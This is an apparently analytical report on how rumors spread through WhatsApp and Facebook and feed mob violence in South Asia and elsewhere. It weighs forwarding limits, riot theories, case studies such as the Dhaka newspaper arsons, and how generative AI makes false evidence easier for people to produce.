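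Melo and colleagues simulated forwarding limits of 256, 20 and five chats on their maps of real groups in India, Brazil and Indonesia. A message started with one random user, and everyone in a group that received it had some chance of passing it on, up to the limit. The lower limits made the message spread at least ten times more slowly, but a sufficiently catchy message still reached the whole network. When they added realistic delays between posts, 60 per cent of the Indian users saw the message in the first 200 minutes, even with a limit of five.

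Messages probably spread more slowly in a village than in the simulation, which used public political groups. The Indian groups also contained a lot of automated, spam-like posting. The simulation predates the one-chat limit, the only limit that makes a message die out in the calculation above. Still, it is good evidence that a limit of five mainly delays the spread of messages.

The 2020 limit was meant to give accurate information a chance to catch up with false messages, according to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020). Such a delay helps only if someone uses it to correct the rumor. But in the district around Rainpada, the police had already spent six weeks denying the rumor, and people there still believed it.

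### Many versions of one story

The one-chat limit takes effect only after a message has been through a chain of five forwards. Suppose someone posts a warning in a group with 30 readers, and each round of forwarding reaches three times as many new readers as the one before. The fifth round alone would reach 7,290 people. Rainpada had about a thousand residents, so a message could reach everyone in a hamlet like that before the strictest limit applied.

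The forwarding count also starts from zero for each new version of a story. WABetaInfo explains that every message contains a hidden counter, which goes up each time someone forwards it. The counter does not record who sent the message or what it is about, so WhatsApp cannot detect that two clips with different pictures tell the same story. If ten versions circulate, each can spread widely before it reaches the limit, and someone who receives three of them may think that three separate sources agree.

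Kidnapping rumors change constantly. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News reported that in July 2019, people in India shared footage of a 2017 prison riot in Brazil as evidence that large gangs of Rohingya Muslims were abducting children in Madhya Pradesh. During another wave of attacks, in Uttar Pradesh, The Quint found that residents of a single village gave conflicting accounts of what the kidnappers had done. In Colombia, Garimella and colleagues kept finding a false story about escaped convicts who abduct children. It had circulated in Latin America since 2016, and altered versions sometimes appeared on the same day in groups far apart.

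In *Don’t Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) studied about 10 million messages from public political groups in Brazil. Where WhatsApp had labelled a picture or other media file as forwarded many times, 59 per cent of the duplicates lacked the label. This casts some doubt on the reported 70 per cent drop, because a fall in labelled messages could overstate the fall in what people saw.

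### Did the limits reduce lynchings?

WhatsApp introduced the five-chat limit in late July 2018, and very few attacks over child-kidnapping rumors followed that year. A database kept by the Indian site FactChecker recorded 69 such attacks in 2018, 94 per cent of them between May and July, according to Scroll.in. The limit may have helped, but other causes could also explain the drop. By the time it was introduced, police had arrested many suspects, news of the killings had spread across the country, and one state had briefly shut down mobile internet. The panic might also have faded on its own.

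The attacks resumed a year later, while the limit was still in force. In August 2019, mobs in Bihar killed five people in eight attacks. ThePrint's *Child-lifting rumours send UP mobs on thrashing spree* reports 37 police cases in Uttar Pradesh in one month. Scroll.in concluded that the previous year's measures had achieved little. The more recent attacks, including those of 2026, happened under the stricter one-chat limit.

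FactChecker's list, *Child Lifting Rumours*, includes 42 attacks between late July and mid-October 2019. It attributes only one of them to rumors on social media and nearly all the others to "suspicion". This probably understates the role of phones. The police chief of Patna, Bihar's capital, told FactChecker that rumors, especially on social media, had led to most of the attacks there, according to an article that Scroll.in republished. She said mobs had attacked people from nearby neighbourhoods as well as outsiders, and sometimes parents walking with their own children.

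In some of the 42 cases, though, the decisive rumor seems to have spread only locally, by word of mouth. Two geologists surveying near a village in Bihar shared their fruit with some children. One child went home, a rumor started that strangers were luring children with fruit, and villagers came with weapons and beat both men. In Ghaziabad, near Delhi, a mob beat a young woman after two relatives of the man she was seeing spread the accusation. Forwarding limits cannot stop rumors that spread in conversation, although earlier WhatsApp messages may have made these people readier to believe them.

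The limits may still have prevented some attacks, and the 2019 wave might have been larger without them. Nobody can test this properly, because WhatsApp introduced the limit throughout India at once, which left no comparable districts without it.

The attacks from late July 2019 onwards seem to have been less deadly than earlier ones. FactChecker's database had 44 deaths in 87 attacks between 2012 and late August 2019, or about one death for every two attacks. The descriptions of the 42 attacks from late July to mid-October mention nine deaths, or about one for every five. Both counts include attacks in Bihar that August, but excluding them would still leave the first at about one death for every two attacks. Journalists may have started to report minor beatings they would once have ignored. Faster policing is another possible reason, since police rescued a victim alive in at least eight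 of the 42 descriptions. A forwarding limit cannot easily explain the difference, because it acts before a crowd forms and does not affect how severe the beating is.

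## Why some rumors lead to attacks and most do not

The rumor about drone thieves led to the lynching of Hariom in 2025, but nobody has reported a killing in most of the 300 or more villages where it spread. This suggests that the rumor alone was not enough to cause an attack.

Researchers usually learn about a rumor because an attack followed it, then work backwards to find out what people had seen and heard. They rarely visit places where a rumor spread and no attack followed, so ordinary features of rumors can look dangerous. In an invented example, 900 of the 1,000 rumors that circulate in a year come with a picture, and 1 per cent of rumors lead to an attack whether or not they have a picture. Nine of the 10 attacks would then follow a rumor with a picture, and a researcher who studied only the attacks could wrongly conclude that pictures made them more likely.

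A list of attacks can show that a feature is unnecessary if at least one attack happened without it. For example, thousands of people gathered before the killing of Dipu Chandra Das, although investigators found no post, picture or recording. Showing that a feature raises the risk is harder because it requires a count of the rumors that did not lead to attacks, and nobody has one for South Asia. The closest substitute is an occasional well-documented near miss, such as the chain messages that spread throughout Myanmar in 2017 without causing bloodshed.

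### Justification, organizers and dangerous speech

Scholars who study riots disagree about how much the rumor matters. The American political scientist Donald Horowitz compared about 150 riots between ethnic groups in *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001). The rumors that preceded them were typically about an attack that the other group had made or was about to make. Horowitz argued that such a rumor makes violence seem justified, because people who expect an attack can think of killing as self-defence. When everyone is repeating the same accusation, each person can also infer that others are ready to act.

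If Horowitz is right, people who use a rumor as an excuse to attack may soon find another excuse once the rumor is corrected, as the succession of rumors in Kandy suggests. The theory fits Rainpada less well, because the villagers there seem to have feared the strangers rather than wanted a reason to attack them.

Paul Brass, another political scientist, put much more weight on organizers. He studied the north Indian city of Aligarh over several decades, and in *The Production of Hindu-Muslim Violence in Contemporary India* (2003) he described "institutionalized riot systems", standing networks of politicians, activists, local toughs and others, each with an informal role. Some keep hostility alive between riots by publicizing every scuffle or insult. Others decide when to turn an incident into a riot, usually when they can gain from it politically. On this view the trigger explains very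 little, because minor incidents happen all the time. The eleven-day delay at Ramu is easier to understand if somebody was waiting for a good moment.

This theory is hard to test because investigators look for a network after a riot. They can usually find politicians and activists who knew each other, but they might find the same in a town that had no riot. Brass partly avoided the problem by following one city through both riots and calm periods.

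Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, a research group in the United States, asks a more practical question: how can anyone tell which messages are risky? She defines dangerous speech as any expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against members of another group. Her framework has five elements:

- **Message:** whether it portrays the other group as less than human, for example, or as a deadly threat.
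- **Speaker:** how much influence the person has over this audience.
- **Audience:** whether these people are already fearful or resentful.
- **Context:** the social and historical background, such as earlier violence or competition for land.
- **Medium:** how the message reaches people, and whether they hear anything else.

A message can be dangerous without scoring high on all five. The veiled posts by Weerasinghe's group in Sri Lanka would score low on message but high on speaker and context. The framework works well as a list of questions, but it has no rule for weighting the answers, so two careful people could reach different conclusions about the same post.

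### One person in a crowd of 100

A perfect description of the message and its audience might still not predict a riot, because people in a crowd also respond to what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 90 has more to lose from an arrest, or less to gain from the riot, and waits until 90 others have joined.

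In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. The person with threshold 2 then sees two rioters and joins, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting.

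If the person whose threshold is 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join a lone rioter, and the riot would end there. The crowd's average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, a change too small for any opinion survey to detect.

Granovetter expresses the process as an equation:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at one moment, and F gives the share whose thresholds are at or below that level. The riot stops growing when the two sides are equal. The sudden jump in the example doesn't depend on its artificially neat thresholds. If the thresholds of 100 people instead follow a bell curve with an average of 25, raising the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, from 12 to 13 changes the equation's result from about four rioters to nearly 100.

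Granovetter warns against judging people's characters from the result. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens who watched a troublemaker break a window, although the crowds differ by only one person in 100. The same caution applies to messages, because one warning could lead to a killing in one village and an argument in another that is almost identical. A moderator or program that sees only the text can at best estimate whether one message is riskier than another.

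Real crowds may be somewhat more predictable than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact mix of people. When the person with threshold 2 joins early on impulse, the riot continues despite the gap in thresholds.

The model also suggests that phones could make attacks more likely without changing what people believe. Granovetter's rioters respond to the number of others they can see. A livestream shows the crowd to people at home, and calls to friends in other villages, like those people made at Rainpada, bring in new people who may have low thresholds.

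### Facebook outages and attacks on refugees in Germany

To find out whether posts cause violence, researchers have to separate the effect of the posts from the effect of the events people are posting about. A shocking crime may lead to both angry posts and attacks, even if the posts themselves have no effect. Comparisons between countries cannot easily separate the two. *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (Ruohonen, 2021) examined 125 countries from 2000 to 2019 and got mixed results. Online disinformation was linked to protests, but political polarization accounted for part of the link. Protests are also a poor proxy for mob attacks, since most protests are peaceful.

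The best-known attempt to isolate the effect of social media is *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), which followed 4,466 German municipalities for 111 weeks from January 2015. It used records of 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, including 225 arson attacks and 534 assaults. Each week, the researchers counted the posts that mentioned refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. They tested whether attacks rose more in municipalities where a larger share of people used that page.

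Müller and Schwarz compared a week with many posts about refugees to a week with few, in two places whose use of the AfD's page differed by a typical amount. In the week with many posts, attacks rose more in the place with more users. The extra rise was equal to about 35 per cent of the average attack rate. Local votes for the AfD did not explain this difference.

Places where many people use a far-right page may differ from other places in other ways, so the researchers also examined periods when people lost access to Facebook. They identified eight major Facebook outages and 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week. During the local outages, attacks were about 70 per cent below average, and the link between posts and attacks disappeared.

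The 70 per cent figure is uncertain because it depends on the absence of very few attacks. The study recorded about one incident for every 150 weeks in a given municipality, so 313 such weeks would normally include only about two. Müller and Schwarz tested whether chance could explain the result by assigning outages at random 500 times, and 97 per cent of the random versions gave weaker results. The results from nationwide Facebook outages also point in the same direction. Together, this is fairly good evidence that social media increased the attacks, but weak evidence of how much.

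Müller and Schwarz argue that social media posts spread hatred that has other sources, such as local xenophobia. They do not claim that social media cause such crimes "out of thin air". The effect was smaller in weeks when the European football championship or Donald Trump's election dominated the news. In the journal version (2021), they add that right-wing posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports.

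A later study suggests that removing posts can reduce violence slightly. In 2017 Germany passed a law to fine large platforms up to 50 million euros for failing to remove hateful content. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that anti-refugee incidents then fell by 1 per cent more in municipalities with a higher share of AfD followers. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. Survey answers showed no improvement in attitudes to refugees. The law therefore seems to have made it harder for attackers to coordinate, but not to have changed what people believed.

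That result is probably more relevant to South Asia than the 35 per cent figure, because mobs also have to coordinate. But neither study measured the effect of a particular rumor. The posts were about refugees in general, and most of the recorded incidents were property damage that did not require a crowd of hundreds. Müller and Schwarz found no clear effect on incidents during demonstrations, the type that most resembles a mob attack. The German studies support the idea that long-running hostility on social media can add to violence, but not the idea that a false picture sets off a lynching.

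### Hashtags and internet shutdowns in India

The closest Indian equivalent is *Online speech and communal conflict* (2025), in which Schutte, Karell and Barrett analysed 22.4 million posts from Koo, a now-closed social network that was popular with Hindu nationalists. Their main comparison covers 99 attacks on religious minorities in ten northern and central states between September 2020 and February 2022. Some of these attacks were harassment or intimidation rather than physical violence.

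The study compared two kinds of hashtag on Koo. One praised the god Ram with a phrase that many Hindus use sincerely but attackers have also used as a battle cry. The other named Kabir, a 15th-century saint associated with harmony between Hindus and Muslims. Attacks were more frequent the day after the Ram hashtags made up a larger share of activity on Koo, and less frequent the day after the Kabir hashtags did. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a one-percentage-point increase in the Ram hashtags' share was associated with about 9 per cent more attacks than usual.

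The researchers tested this link in several ways. If people were only posting about violence that had already happened, attacks would have predicted hashtags, but they did not. Hashtags about cricket did not predict attacks. The link appeared only after India's ruling party endorsed Koo in February 2021, when more of its supporters joined. *Online speech and communal conflict* reports that the link also disappeared during internet outages, not counting shutdowns that officials ordered because of communal tension. The researchers still describe the evidence as consistent with a causal effect rather than proof of one. They could match posts and attacks only by state, and an Indian state can have more people than Germany.

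Most of these posts contained no factual claim, so a fact-checker would have had nothing to correct. The result therefore gives more support to the idea that an existing hostile story matters than to the idea that false evidence does. Schutte and colleagues also cite research on Myanmar in which access to Facebook seems to have increased violence only in places that were already very tense, while it reduced conflict overall.

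If phones help crowds to form, an internet shutdown should prevent some attacks. Human Rights Watch's *India* reports that Indian officials shut down the internet 127 times in the three years to December 2022, not counting shutdowns in Jammu and Kashmir. They ordered 54 of these shutdowns because of protests and 18 because of communal violence.

In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Jan Rydzak found that people in India tend to replace peaceful tactics with violent ones during an internet shutdown. A peaceful march requires more communication than a riot, so losing the internet may hinder the march more. Ruohonen found that, across countries, shutdowns tend to reduce the number of protests. Both findings could be true if shutdowns lead to fewer gatherings but make the remaining ones more violent.

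However, officials order shutdowns where they expect trouble, so violence during a shutdown might have happened without it. Politics also affects where they order them. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, found that the pattern of Indian shutdowns fits a strategy of targeting political opponents. A fairer test might use the 37 shutdowns in the Human Rights Watch count that officials ordered to stop cheating in exams, since exam dates have little to do with the risk of a riot.

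These studies cover protests and riots across whole districts or states over periods of days. They cannot show whether a shutdown would stop a lynching like the one at Rainpada, which began too quickly for any official to order a shutdown in time.

### The attacks on two Dhaka newspapers

On December 18, 2025, a few hours after the killing of Dipu Chandra Das, mobs in Dhaka set fire to the offices of The Daily Star and Prothom Alo, two of Bangladesh's leading newspapers. They then burned Chhayanaut, a cultural institution. The next evening, another mob burned the office of Udichi, a cultural organisation.

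The trigger was the death of Sharif Osman Bin Hadi, an activist who was expected to stand in the February election. He had been shot on December 12, and Bangladeshis learned of his death at about 9:40 pm on December 18. Facebook users had been claiming that the newspapers had created the conditions for the shooting. This claim fitted an older accusation that both papers secretly served India. Two Bangladeshi commentators abroad, Elias Hossain in New York and Pinaki Bhattacharya in France, had promoted that accusation for more than a year.

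The best record of the night is an analysis of 3,064 Facebook posts by The Daily Star and Dismislab, a fact-checking organisation, which appears in Asia News Network's *Mob attacks on Bangladeshi papers The Daily Star, Prothom Alo scripted* (2026). Users in two large public groups were calling for the destruction of both offices by December 15, three days before the attacks. On the night itself, the posts and the violence developed together:

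| Time | On Facebook | On the streets |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 pm | At least 9 direct calls for violence | Protesters gather in central Dhaka |
| 11–11:45 pm | 34 more calls | A small group arrives at Prothom Alo at 11:15, grows, and attacks at 11:45 |
| Midnight | Hossain tells people to come to Prothom Alo | The mob sets the building on fire at about 12:05 |
| 12:20 am | Hossain sends people to The Daily Star | Within four minutes, a mob is throwing stones there |
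| 12:35 am | Others also call for violence or celebrate it | Attackers break into The Daily Star and start fires |
| About 1:30 am | Users have repeatedly named Chhayanaut as a target | Attackers set Chhayanaut on fire |
| 7 pm, December 19 | At least 10 threats against Udichi since the night before | A mob attacks Udichi |

Hossain's midnight post drew nearly 77,000 reactions, comments and other engagements within an hour, and a second post five minutes later drew more than 95,000. The 87 posts by other people between midnight and 12:30 am drew just over 30,000 in total. One well-known speaker got far more attention than dozens of ordinary users, which fits the emphasis on speakers in Benesch's framework.

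Some of the larger totals are difficult to compare. The analysis counts more than 2.67 million engagements on four of Hossain's later posts, but only 360,455 likes, shares and comments on 958 posts that called for or celebrated the attacks overnight. The second total must exclude Hossain's posts or use a different measure of engagement.

Sources disagree on whether Hossain's calls came before the first attack. BOOM's *Two YouTubers Orchestrated Mob Violence In Bangladesh From Thousands Of Miles Away* (2026) reports that he called for Prothom Alo's destruction minutes after the news of Hadi's death, and that vandalism had begun by 11 pm. The Daily Star and Dismislab put his first direct call of the night at midnight, 15 minutes after the attack began. Their timeline is more reliable because it gives a time for each post, and BOOM's article gets the year of the attack wrong in its opening sentence.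 If their timeline is right, Hossain cannot have started the attack on Prothom Alo that night, though he may well have enlarged it and sent part of the crowd to The Daily Star.

The Daily Star was investigating an attack on itself. Prothom Alo, which was also attacked, credits the reporting to Zyma Islam, who had posted a plea for help from inside the burning Daily Star building. Their involvement is a reason for caution about the word "scripted" in the headline, but less so about the times, which come from public posts.

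Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026) cites the analysis as evidence of a direct link between online incitement and the attacks. The strongest sign of such a link is the move to The Daily Star four minutes after Hossain's post. But people also posted because a crowd had already formed. A 21-year-old student in another city, who had written that the newspapers were about to meet their end, said he had seen people on the streets and wanted to spread the word.

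Direct calls and celebrations outnumbered posts that built up the hostile story by about 20 to one. This ratio isn't evidence that the story mattered less, because the investigators searched for the targets' names in posts from a single week and so left out nearly all of the year-long campaign. By that week, a short post with a place and a time was enough, because readers had already heard what the newspapers had supposedly done.

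Earlier calls by the same two commentators provide a rough comparison. In October 2024, according to BOOM, crowds surrounded the newspapers' offices, but heavy security prevented major damage. In February 2025 both men urged people to demolish the family home of the former prime minister Sheikh Hasina. Soldiers arrived but then withdrew, and the crowd demolished the house with bulldozers. In March Bhattacharya called for people to take over the Communist Party's office in Dhaka, but the attempt failed because the defenders outnumbered the attackers.

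The speakers and platforms were much the same each time, but the outcomes differed. Local resistance seems to explain the difference better than the wording of the calls. BOOM chose these examples to show a pattern of escalation, so they are not a representative sample, but they include calls that failed, which most accounts of mob violence leave out.

The mob met little resistance on December 18. Several officers said privately that they had received no instructions to intervene. Dhaka's police commissioner later blamed a traffic jam, while another senior officer said that intervening might have led to shooting and called it an achievement that nobody had died. The mob turned back fire engines while 29 people were trapped in The Daily Star's building, and rescuers did not reach them until after 4 am. Meta, Facebook's owner, removed Hossain's page that afternoon, more than 12 hours after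 the fires. The attack on Udichi came later still, about 19 hours after the first attack, when the police and Meta had had ample warning.

### Weighing the eight features

Evidence that an occasion to gather raises the risk of violence comes from India as well as Dhaka. In *The Economic Costs of Religious Riots in India*, Iyer, Petrukhin and Shrivastava estimate the risk of riots from 1994 to 2013 using major Hindu festivals that fall on a Friday, when large numbers of Muslims meet for weekly prayers. The day a festival falls on does not depend on local hatred, so this is better evidence than a series of case histories.

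In the table below, a feature is "necessary" if an attack could hardly happen without it. It is "aggravating" if some comparison suggests that it makes attacks more likely or more destructive. It is "unproven" if it often appears before attacks and may matter, but nobody has adequately compared those attacks with rumors that did not lead to violence.

| Feature | Kind of evidence | How it looks |
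|---|---|---|
| 1. Immediate threat to children, fertility or something sacred | Case histories. The drone rumor and the claims about the Dhaka newspapers had no such threat at their centre. | Unproven, and not necessary |
| 2. Target people can recognize and reach | Case histories and simple logic, since a crowd needs somebody or something to attack. | Necessary, but too common to predict an attack |
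| 3. Apparent evidence | Case histories. Investigators found none behind the killing of Dipu Chandra Das. | Unproven, and not necessary |
| 4. Local language and detail | Case histories, with no comparison between rumors that had local details and rumors that lacked them. | Unproven |
| 5. Repeated delivery by trusted people | Interviews about forwarding, and engagement figures from Dhaka. Neither measures the effect on attacks. | Unproven, though probably aggravating |
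| 6. Existing hostile story | Statistical studies by Müller and Schwarz and Schutte and colleagues. The killing of Taslima Begum Renu shows that attacks can happen without one. | Aggravating |
| 7. Call or occasion to gather | The festival dates used by Iyer and colleagues, the German moderation law and the timings in Dhaka. | Some way to gather is necessary; organizers are aggravating |
| 8. Weak or late official response | Case histories, and the contrast between October 2024 and December 2025 in Dhaka. | Aggravating, especially once a crowd has formed |

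## What generative AI changes in making false evidence

Whoever turned the Karachi safety video into evidence of a kidnapping in Bangalore had to start with someone else's footage. A person can now describe a scene to a generative model and get a picture or short video of it, even if it never happened. This makes false evidence much easier to produce. But false evidence is only one of the eight features, and a crowd killed Dipu Chandra Das even though investigators found no picture or recording.

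### Which of the eight features AI changes

The ratings in this table show how much easier AI makes each feature to produce. A large change doesn't necessarily mean many more attacks, because AI helps most with apparent evidence, whose effect on violence is still unproven.

| Feature | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Immediate threat to children, fertility or something sacred | Hardly | People told stories about stolen children and secret sterilization long before AI. |
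| 2. Target people can recognize and reach | Somewhat | A fake can show a real person committing an offence, but it cannot bring that person within a crowd's reach. |
| 3. Apparent evidence | Much | Almost anyone can make a picture, video or recording of an invented event. |
| 4. Local language and detail | Much | One person can adapt a story to many places and languages. |
| 5. Repeated delivery by trusted people | Somewhat | Many versions can look like independent confirmation, but relatives and neighbours still have to pass them on. |
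| 6. Existing hostile story | Somewhat | Cheap content can repeat an old accusation more often, to people who mostly know it already. |
| 7. Call or occasion to gather | Hardly | A phone call is enough to summon people, and AI cannot supply trucks or petrol. |
| 8. Weak or late official response | Hardly | AI does not change how many officers come or what orders they have, though it can confuse them about what is real. |

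Some of the best evidence on what people gain from AI comes from *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the time of both countries' 2024 elections. The interviewees in India included influencers, political consultants and advertisers who made political content, as well as fact-checkers and journalists who tried to counter false content. AI helped more with working across languages, turning text into video and rewording the same message many times than with making realistic pictures, which people could often get with simple editing.

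Generative AI can help people work in languages they don't speak. Local staff in other regions used ChatGPT to translate their language into rough English for a consultant from northern India, who could then work anywhere in the country. Someone spreading a false accusation could benefit just as much. The 2018 warning about men near Sakri was in Marathi because a Marathi-language channel had made it, but an outsider with a generative model could now produce a similar warning in Marathi. Daepp and colleagues add that AI was still limited in many of India's less-used languages, though their fieldwork dates from mid-2024 and probably understates what models can do today.

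A model can write a story in fluent Marathi, but somebody nearby has to supply the other details that make it local, such as the fact that five strangers got off a bus near Rainpada that morning.

The number of versions matters because people take repetition as confirmation. Researchers use the term "AIPasta" for rewording a message with AI so that many posts look like the work of different people. In an experiment that Daepp and colleagues cite, people were more likely to see a real consensus in such posts than in identical copies. On WhatsApp, each new version also starts with a forwarding count of zero.

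AI could matter most to people accused of blasphemy, because a synthetic voice or face can link an insult to a particular person. After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, an AI-generated image showed a man who looked like one of the wounded, Arsen Ostrovsky, smiling while a woman applied fake blood to his face. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that people responded with antisemitic abuse and threats. They also report that audio-only fakes are the hardest to assess, because experts often can't reach a firm conclusion and a skilled human impersonator may have made the recording.

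A picture can keep a hostile story going without fooling anyone. The consultant's team deliberately made one political image look like a cartoon, because people who already agreed with its message did not care whether it was real. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* describes an AI-made video from rural India in which a muscular Hindu monk makes hateful remarks about Muslims, a message that did not depend on anyone believing the monk existed.

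Lists of AI incidents probably miss much of this gradual harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases that define an incident as a single event. Years of hostile videos would not qualify unless one of them led to something newsworthy. The paper found that most incidents harmed people other than the user of the AI system, as a lynching would.

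Many of the Indian creators Daepp and colleagues interviewed avoided outright deception because they feared being prosecuted or losing clients. This is only partly reassuring, because people who post anonymously or from abroad have less to fear, and anyone who had fabricated an accusation against a neighbour was unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

### Vadodara, September 2025

On the night of September 19, 2025, Muslims in the old city of Vadodara, in Gujarat, India, protested against a social media post that they said had insulted their religion. Groups from another community then came out, and the two sides threw stones at each other. Gujarat Samachar's *Outrage in Vadodara’s Yakutpura over AI-generated post* (2025) reports that a man had made the post with AI.

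The Week's *Social media post triggers violence in Vadodara*, a PTI news agency report, gives the police version. A deputy commissioner said that 500 to 600 Muslims had thrown stones and vandalized vehicles, and did not mention a second group taking part. A few people were hurt, including police officers. Police detained about 50 people and opened two cases, one against the person who posted the content and another against the rioters. According to Gujarat Samachar, the crowd at the police station left once officers confirmed they had registered a complaint.

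The Week doesn't mention AI, and Gujarat Samachar doesn't explain how anyone knew that AI had made the post. But whether AI made it would hardly have mattered to the protesters. They objected to the content and to the man who had published it; the post hadn't tricked them into believing in an event that never happened. Labeling the image as synthetic would not have made it any less insulting.

The obvious composite at Nasirnagar caused the same kind of anger in 2016 without generative AI. In Vadodara, AI may have saved the man some time or made the image more striking, but he could probably have caused the same offence with ordinary software or a few typed sentences.

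### Ujjain, September 2026

The unrest in Ujjain, a city in the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, began with a real demolition. On Monday, September 28, 2026, the authorities removed part of the historic Shahi Masjid, a mosque, to widen a road ahead of the Simhastha, a Hindu festival due in 2028.

Police said posts had falsely claimed that the authorities were demolishing the entire mosque. Some compared it to the Babri Masjid, the mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu crowd tore down in 1992. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) cites officials as saying that the mosque committee had agreed to the removal of only the affected part. Nai Dunia gives the size of that part as 10 feet.

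That morning, a large crowd moved towards the mosque and pushed through the barricades. People threw stones, and police used batons and tear gas. The New Indian Express' *Madhya Pradesh* (2026) reports that the authorities had deployed more than 2,500 police, so a lack of officers did not start the trouble. By that evening, police had opened a case against seven people, including social media creators, and detained 15, according to Outlook India's *Ujjain Police Begin Crackdown On Social Media Creators After Shahi Masjid Clashes* (2026). A day later, Nai Dunia put the total at eight cases against more than 30 people. Police had also opened a case against four young men who called themselves influencers, over rumors and AI-made content.

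Most of what connects AI to the clash comes from the police:

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| The authorities were removing part of the mosque | Officials and reporters |
| People had gathered there overnight | Police and The New Indian Express |
| The mosque committee had agreed to the partial removal | Officials |
| Posts said that the whole mosque was coming down | Police |
| Some of the clips were AI-made | Police |
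| The posts and clips drew the crowd | Police |
| People came from outside the district to cause trouble | Police |

The police may be right about all of this, but they had used force against the crowd, and it suited them to blame influencers and outsiders rather than the decision to cut into a mosque. In the account reported by Nai Dunia and Jagran, they do not describe what the AI-made clips showed or how officers recognized them as AI. The authorities also kept journalists out of the area from 10 am on Tuesday, which made independent checking harder.

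The timing raises further doubts about how much the clips mattered. Officers told Nai Dunia that people had started gathering at the mosque on Sunday night. The newspaper's account suggests that the AI-made clips appeared on Monday morning. If so, they cannot explain the overnight crowd, but two appeals from Sunday might. According to police, one man used Instagram that day to ask people to come to a nearby square, and a video on another man's account asked them to be at the mosque at 2 am. On Monday morning, a third man posted a video saying that the police had arrived with an excavator and that everyone should hurry there. Such appeals take only a phone and a few seconds to make, and the police do not seem to have described any of the three as AI-made.

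The claim was also partly true, which made it hard to correct. An official could honestly say that only 10 feet of the mosque would be removed and that the committee had agreed. This would have done little to reassure people who opposed any removal, and the agreement was in dispute. The state president of AIMIM, a mainly Muslim political party, alleged that some people had bargained the mosque away to protect their own businesses. Police had detained him on the day of the clash.

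If AI-made clips exaggerated the demolition, they may have enlarged the crowd or made it angrier. Of the eight features, though, Ujjain had a threat to something sacred, an old hostile story about destroyed mosques, and several calls to gather, none of which needed AI.

### How much viral content is AI-made?

Garimella's study gives an early figure for how much widely forwarded WhatsApp content in rural India was made with AI. About 400 people donated data from more than 1,000 groups, including just over 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen of these items, or about half of one per cent at most, were recognizably AI-made. Some of those were false, such as pictures that supposedly showed a new railway station in Ayodhya. Others were propaganda, soft pornography or inspirational messages.

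The real number may have been somewhat higher. The study found no AI-written text, but Garimella acknowledges that such text is hard to recognize. The donors were also a convenience sample from three villages. The figure describes 2023, when image generators were less capable and fewer people used them, so it is not a reliable estimate for today.

Full Fact has more recent figures from Britain, though they measure something else. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24 per cent of the fact checks Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. A year earlier, the share would have been 8 per cent. Full Fact published its first check of AI-generated content only in early 2023.

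The true share of false content in Britain that is AI-made may be lower than a quarter, because fact-checkers do not pick claims at random and may be drawn to striking fakes. Of the 112 items in the study, they were certain that AI was used in 33 and almost certain in another 13. For the rest, they called AI use likely or possible, or did not assess it. Even so, a threefold rise in about a year is too large to ignore, and India and Bangladesh probably saw a similar trend.

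Counts from Indian officials are harder to use. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Fuel Disinformation During CJP Protests in Maharashtra*, a software-generated summary of news reports, describes how police in Maharashtra identified more than 500 social media profiles that had spread deepfakes and other manipulated content during protests. The summary does not separate the AI-made posts from the rest, so it cannot show how common synthetic media were, but it is a reason to look for the police evidence.

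### Which false items could do harm

Full Fact and the University of Westminster wanted to know which of the 112 items could matter in practice. They used a harm-risk model, a structured set of questions that Cunliffe-Jones developed from 250 earlier examples of false information. Fact-checkers record evidence on 14 points, such as how false the claim is, who has seen it and how they responded, and whether it fits a story that people have heard before. They use these points to judge falsity, belief, and the means and motive to act, and an item can fail on any of these:

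- AI images of Venezuela's president in American custody did not give a substantially false idea of events, because American forces really had detained him.
- A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had more than 1.8 million views, but the replies were overwhelmingly sceptical.
- Many people believed a fake video of Hurricane Melissa, but most of them lived nowhere near the storm and could do nothing about it.

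An item also needs a precedent, meaning earlier research in which similar claims contributed to similar harm. By this method, 46 of the 112 items could cause or contribute to specific harms, ranging from financial scams to violence. The researchers stress that this means the conditions for harm were present, not that harm occurred.

Only two items seemed capable of triggering or justifying unrest. One was an image of a supposed mob of migrants with axes in a Birmingham hospital, an incident that never happened. Elon Musk shared the image, and it got more than 1.7 million views. The other purported to show British vigilantes slashing migrants' boats, and might have encouraged imitators. Six more items made false claims about Muslims or migrants that could add to hostility over time. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues think the British riots of summer 2024 followed the same sequence, in which tensions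 build up for years before a trigger turns them into violence. Their items date from 2025 onwards, so they are not evidence of what AI images contributed to those riots.

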